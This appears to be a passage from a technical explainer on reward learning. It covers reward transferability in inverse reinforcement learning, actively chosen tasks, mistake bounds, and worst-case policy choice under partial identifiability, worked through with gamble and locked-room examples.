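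Transfer doesn't always require this much data. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a learned reward function "disentangled" if it gives the same optimal policy as the true one for all transition probabilities in a given set, which may be small. According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), data from one expert can be enough for transfer when the environment changes only slightly, but transfer to any environment requires data from at least two experts in sufficiently different environments.

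#### Choosing the tasks

A learner that can choose the tasks needs only a few of them. Amin and colleagues use an environment where the person can either stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth 0. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty to staying. Suppose staying is worth 0.3 to the person, and the learner knows only that the value is between −1 and 1. The person stays when nothing is added, leaves when the learner subtracts 0.5, and stays when it subtracts 0.25, so the value must be between 0.25 and 0.5. Each task halves the range for every state at once, so ten tasks determine all the values to within 0.001, however many states there are.

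When the learner can't choose the tasks, it may never find the reward function, for instance if every task is the same. Amin and colleagues instead limit the number of mistakes. The agent proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates a better one whenever the loss exceeds ε. With d unknown reward parameters, the number of mistakes grows no faster than d² ln(d/ε), even if an adversary picks the tasks. This guarantee is useful when mistakes do little harm, but much less useful if one mistake could be catastrophic. It also assumes that the person notices every large loss and can demonstrate the optimal behaviour.

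*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) studies a learner that can choose only from a given list of environments. The learner first cycles through all of them to get a rough estimate, then picks those that reduce its uncertainty most. The paper proves a guarantee for transfer to any transition probabilities, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the list. The method also needed significantly fewer demonstrations in experiments. Most of this research uses demonstrations, so its numbers don't carry over directly to comparisons, but a designer can apply the same idea by asking raters about the situations in which the remaining reward functions disagree.

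### Choosing for the worst case

When no more data are available, the learner can take the remaining reward functions into account instead of picking one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. For planning, the loss is the difference between the best achievable return and the return of the chosen policy. They call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for that use:

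uninformativeness = the minimum over choices x of the maximum over fitting reward functions R of loss(R, x)

The framework uses rewards that ignore the next state, but its definition of uninformativeness also works for the gamble. Suppose a regret rater has revealed that risky averages 0.1 with a fair coin, and the learner also knows that w − l lies between 0.4 and 2.2. The candidate rewards then range from C to A. If the coin stays fair, risky is the better choice under all of them, so the uninformativeness is 0.

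If the chance of winning falls to 0.4, the average of risky lies between −0.12 and 0.06. If risky is played with probability x, the loss is at most 0.12x when safe is best and at most 0.06(1 − x) when risky is best. The larger of these two bounds is smallest when they are equal, at x = 1/3.

| Policy with a 40% chance of winning | Largest possible loss | Lowest possible average reward |
|---|---|---|
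| Always risky | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Always safe | 0.06 | 0 |
| Risky one time in three | 0.04 | −0.04 |

The uninformativeness is therefore 0.04. It would be 0.99 if the learner knew only that the rewards lie between −10 and 10, and infinite if the rewards had no known limits. Asking a regret rater about the new coin would reduce it to 0. Unlike the yes-or-no test of whether data suffice for a use, this measure shows how much the remaining ambiguity matters and which further data would help.

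The last two columns of the table favour different policies. Minimising the largest loss counts missed opportunities as well as harm, which can lead to reckless behaviour. Suppose staying outside a locked room is worth 1 and entering could be worth anything from −10 to 10. The largest possible loss is 9 from staying and 11 from entering, so an agent that minimises the largest loss enters with probability 0.45. An agent that maximises its lowest possible reward stays outside. Maximising the lowest possible reward is the better choice when the main concern is avoiding harm, although it can make an agent refuse anything unfamiliar.

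Finding the best worst case can be hard in larger problems. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles only the task of estimating how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest values of this difference under the reward functions that fit the feedback, and returns the midpoint. In their illustration, six pieces of feedback left a range from −0.62 to 1.02, so the estimate was 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. Using an arbitrary reward function that fit the feedback could have given an error of up to 1.64, twice the maximum for the midpoint. The range still doesn't show which policy is better, because it includes both negative and positive values.

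The guarantee holds only if the true reward function is among the candidates. Suppose A is true and the regret rater has β = 2, but the learner assumes β = 1. It infers that risky averages 0.2 with a fair coin, when the true average is 0.1. With the same limits on w − l and a 40% chance of winning, it plays risky 89% of the time and calculates that it can lose at most 0.018, but the actual loss is 0.107.
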